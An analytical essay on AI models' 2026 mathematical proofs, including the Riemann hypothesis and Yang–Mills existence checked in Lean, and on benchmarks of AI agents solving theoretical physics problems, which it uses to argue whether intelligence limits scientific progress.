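The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, holds that the most extreme focusing of waves must be brief, so that at a typical moment waves focus far less than in the worst case. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October, and that the proof had been formalized in Lean a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The proof relies on a new differential equation, so the model did more than search through existing methods. In the same announcement, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis,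 a claim about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Most experts had believed it, and hundreds of papers had assumed it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out in a regular way as numbers get larger but look erratic close up. Mathematicians have a standard formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for x above about 2,700 the estimate is wrong by less than

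√x × ln(x) / 25

where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is too high by 38,263, and the hypothesis guarantees an error of no more than about 1.1 million. Computers can confirm this for any particular x they can reach, but only a proof covers every x.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed but improved a longstanding result on a related question. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he and Claude had found together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, first in an easier setting and then in one where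 he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. An outsider cannot tell how far either would have got alone. It is also unclear how much of the improvement since August came from a better model and how much from expert guidance.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper to explain it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. No one could read it all, so other mathematicians checked it by computer. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did this:

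- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written checkers accepted every step. Two of them come with their own proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

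*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files of code. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

Mathematicians therefore had an answer to a 167-year-old problem about a day after the proof appeared, whereas physicists waited 48 years to learn whether the Higgs boson existed. But to understand the proof, mathematicians still have to work out what the new ideas in the code are. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI similarly calls its own proofs "a form of raw research data".

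Old problems gave way with no new instruments and no reform of the universities, as defenders of raw intelligence would predict.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

The best test of the same ability in physics is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from current research. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected the problems from specialists around the world. Each answer was easy to check but hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one problem in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer.

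One problem is to find the Page time of a particular kind of black hole, roughly when its radiation begins to carry information back out. A published paper contains a similar calculation for a universe with five dimensions, but the problem has four. A physicist would have to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program that solves them accurately near the points where they become singular, and read off the answer. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two of the weaker agents found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

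The agents worked without human hints, once with web access and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost per problem with web access, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
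| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of the problems with web access and 92 percent without it. The whole run with web access cost $116 and replaced perhaps fifty days of experts' work. No single physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of the problems.

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the team showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had made its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and the specialists who had written those solutions found that it was right. The one problem Astra missed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. None of the agents solved it, and its wording involves something of a trick.

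The gap between 98 and 92 percent is too small to interpret, because each agent tried each problem only once under each condition. Astra failed three more problems without the web, and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. If web access made no difference, three changed results would all favor the web one time in eight. GLM did better without the web. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so answers could have leaked.

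Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since some problems rely on formulas that a person would have to look up. This makes the result harder to interpret as a test of raw intelligence, but it is also relevant to the burden of knowledge, because the models can reach the edge of any subfield without years of study and work in all of them at once. If the burden of knowledge were the main thing holding physics back, the models should make an unusually large difference.

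Artificial intelligence has so far made a large difference to how physicists work but little difference to what they know about nature. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models for calculations that used to be too long to do. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in TheoPhysEval, now sends one of his old papers a day through Astra, and it nearly always finds something to point out. (OpenAI gives him a free subscription.) Another physicist found that Claude could reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

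That is a speed-up of about 200 times if a working year is 2,000 hours. But if the calculation took up one year of a five-year doctorate and the rest of the work continued at the old pace, the doctorate would still take four years. Kagan-Kans describes "an explosion of new papers", but physics never had a shortage of papers.

### Why the authors think there has been no breakthrough

AI agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, according to Chandra and colleagues. They point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. A physicist first constructs a theory of some part of the world, then finds a good question to ask of it, and then turns the question into something that can be calculated. TheoPhysEval tests only the calculation that follows these steps.

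They also think agents are poor at changing direction. A good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and in their experience current agents seldom do this well. Agents also seem to lack "taste". When physicists ask for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting.

Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify these impressions, which come from experience and conversation. Their collection could not have shown a breakthrough, because they advised contributors to publish anything important instead of donating it.

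### Whole research projects

Two other groups have measured some of what TheoPhysEval leaves out. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own past research projects, which had taken about 270 days on average. An agent receives the sort of instructions a supervisor gives at the start of a project. It then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose its methods, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the physicist who wrote the task considers essential to the science.

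| Agent | TheoPhysEval, with web access | FrontierPhysics, numbers right | FrontierPhysics, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |

No agent passed more often than Claude Opus 5.5. Physicists read the records of 143 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra to find out why. In 48 percent of the failures its reasoning was not rigorous enough, in 34 percent it lacked an expert's intuition about what mattered, and in 27 percent it handled the literature badly. (A single attempt could fail in several ways.) A typical lapse in rigour was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. GPT-6 Astra seldom lacked knowledge of physics or miscalculated.

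These figures probably understate the agents' performance somewhat, because nine of Astra's 168 attempts failed due to faults in the grading. There is also no fair human comparison. The physicists' own papers scored 96 percent, but those physicists had written the criteria and spent months on the work.

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in slightly older models. Its 50 tasks come from published papers, mostly on how matter responds to intense, extremely short pulses of light. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, fully answered the research question in 33 percent of attempts. It met 86 percent of the criteria for setting up a problem, but only 53 percent of those for explaining the physical mechanism behind the result. Even among attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10 for their separate parts, 36 percent left the question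 unresolved.

### A theorem about the strong force

OpenAI's October announcement also included a result on the border between mathematics and physics. The equations that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954 are the basis of the Standard Model. For decades physicists have used them to make calculations that agree with experiment, but nobody had proved that they define a consistent quantum theory in four-dimensional spacetime. An OpenAI model produced a proof on 9 September and another for the full theory of the strong force on 18 September. The Lean versions were complete by mid-October. Proving existence is only half of the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory. The other half is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

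David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for the 1973 discovery about the strong force, led a committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but not whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the construction passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

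Mathematicians already had an agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis to compare the proof with, but five experts had to decide what a correct answer would look like for Yang–Mills theory. Neither the Yang–Mills proof nor the one about fluids gives physicists a new law of nature. Physicists had long assumed that Yang–Mills theory existed. OpenAI notes that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the breakdown shows where the equations stop describing it.

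### Explaining the gap between the two fields

The most obvious reason AI has done less for physics is missing data, which is the reason Amodei gave for particle physics. The agents have the same measurements as everyone else, and those measurements are not enough to determine what dark matter is. But a shortage of data cannot explain why the agents usually failed at whole research projects, because the physicists who supplied those tasks had already completed the research.

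Physics also has no equivalent of Lean. An agent working on a proof can try thousands of approaches and have Lean check the finished proof immediately, but an agent that proposes a theory of dark matter has no such check. The circular checks in FrontierPhysics show the harm this does, because Lean would have rejected a proof that assumed its own conclusion. Still, the lack of a checker cannot be the whole explanation, since the best agents in TheoPhysEval were nearly always right even though they had no answer key either.

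The same two models did much worse on FrontierPhysics, where they had to choose their own methods and decide which errors mattered, than on TheoPhysEval. Weak judgement is the explanation that best fits this drop. It is less certain that the models choose bad questions, since the tasks supplied the questions. People had also chosen the questions in mathematics. Riemann posed his problem in 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute published an exact statement of what would count as solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody can state the problem of dark matter so exactly.

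Finally, there may simply have been too little time. Between 1900 and 1973 physicists changed the basic laws about once every 12 years. Suppose that AI made this ten times faster from early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. The expected number of changes in the following three months would be about 0.2, and the chance of none would be

e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

The lack of a new law is therefore almost no evidence against a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, the chance of finding no new law would fall below 5 percent only after more than three and a half years. A hundredfold speed-up already looks doubtful, because the chance of finding none so far would be only about 13 percent. That estimate does not allow any time for experiments to confirm a new law.

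The agents are also improving quickly. On FrontierPhysics, the pass rate rose from 9.5 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 27.4 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. Kaplan's forecast that AI might mostly replace theorists still has a year or more before its deadline.

High-temperature superconductors could help distinguish between these explanations. Physicists have extensive data on them and can test new ideas in an ordinary laboratory, but they still do not agree on a theory.

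| If the main obstacle is | What should happen over the next few years |
|---|---|
| Missing data | AI helps to explain high-temperature superconductors, but dark matter stays a mystery until a new instrument detects something |
| No automatic check | AI solves physics problems that amount to proving a theorem, such as the rest of the Yang–Mills problem, but makes little progress on either superconductors or dark matter |
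| Weak judgement | AI solves problems that able physicists have already made precise, and does little when it has to find its own way |
| Too little time | Success on whole research projects keeps rising, and discoveries follow in many areas without new instruments |

The most informative finding would be a theory from an AI system that correctly predicted which new materials superconduct and at what temperatures, while dark matter remained unexplained. Because the system would have needed good judgement and succeeded without an automatic check, missing data would then be the most likely obstacle in the foundations of physics. If AI instead failed on superconductors for years while it kept solving problems in mathematics, a shortage of data could not be the main reason for that failure.

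### The sceptics' argument applied to mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the reasoning in *Against Intelligence* because mathematicians need hardly any apparatus. Their profession grew after 1950, as the rest of science did, but the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem remained open. Even the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians barely raised American output. Anyone who applied the essay's reasoning about physics to mathematics would have concluded that a shortage of intelligence was not what limited progress, because adding more had failed.

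That conclusion would have been wrong. Both problems were solved within eleven weeks of each other once a different kind of problem-solving ability became available. The fact that adding people brought little progress therefore cannot show that adding ability would also bring little, and the sceptics' argument depends on that inference.

These proofs would not exist without expensive computers, which a sceptic could call apparatus. But the computers produced reasoning, which the sceptics said was not in short supply, rather than observations of nature like those from a particle collider. A better objection is that the agents built on a century of human mathematics, and that an expert guided the search in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Ability was not sufficient by itself, but it was evidently part of what had been missing.

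*Against Intelligence* allowed that a very clever and very fast machine might bring gains in a small range of problems, and a defender of the essay could say that mathematics is that range. This defence gives up the broad claim that intelligence was never the limit, and keeps the narrower claim that it was not the limit in sciences where answers have to come from observation or experiment. The evidence from physics in 2026 is consistent with the narrower claim, since calculation became nearly effortless but no new law followed.
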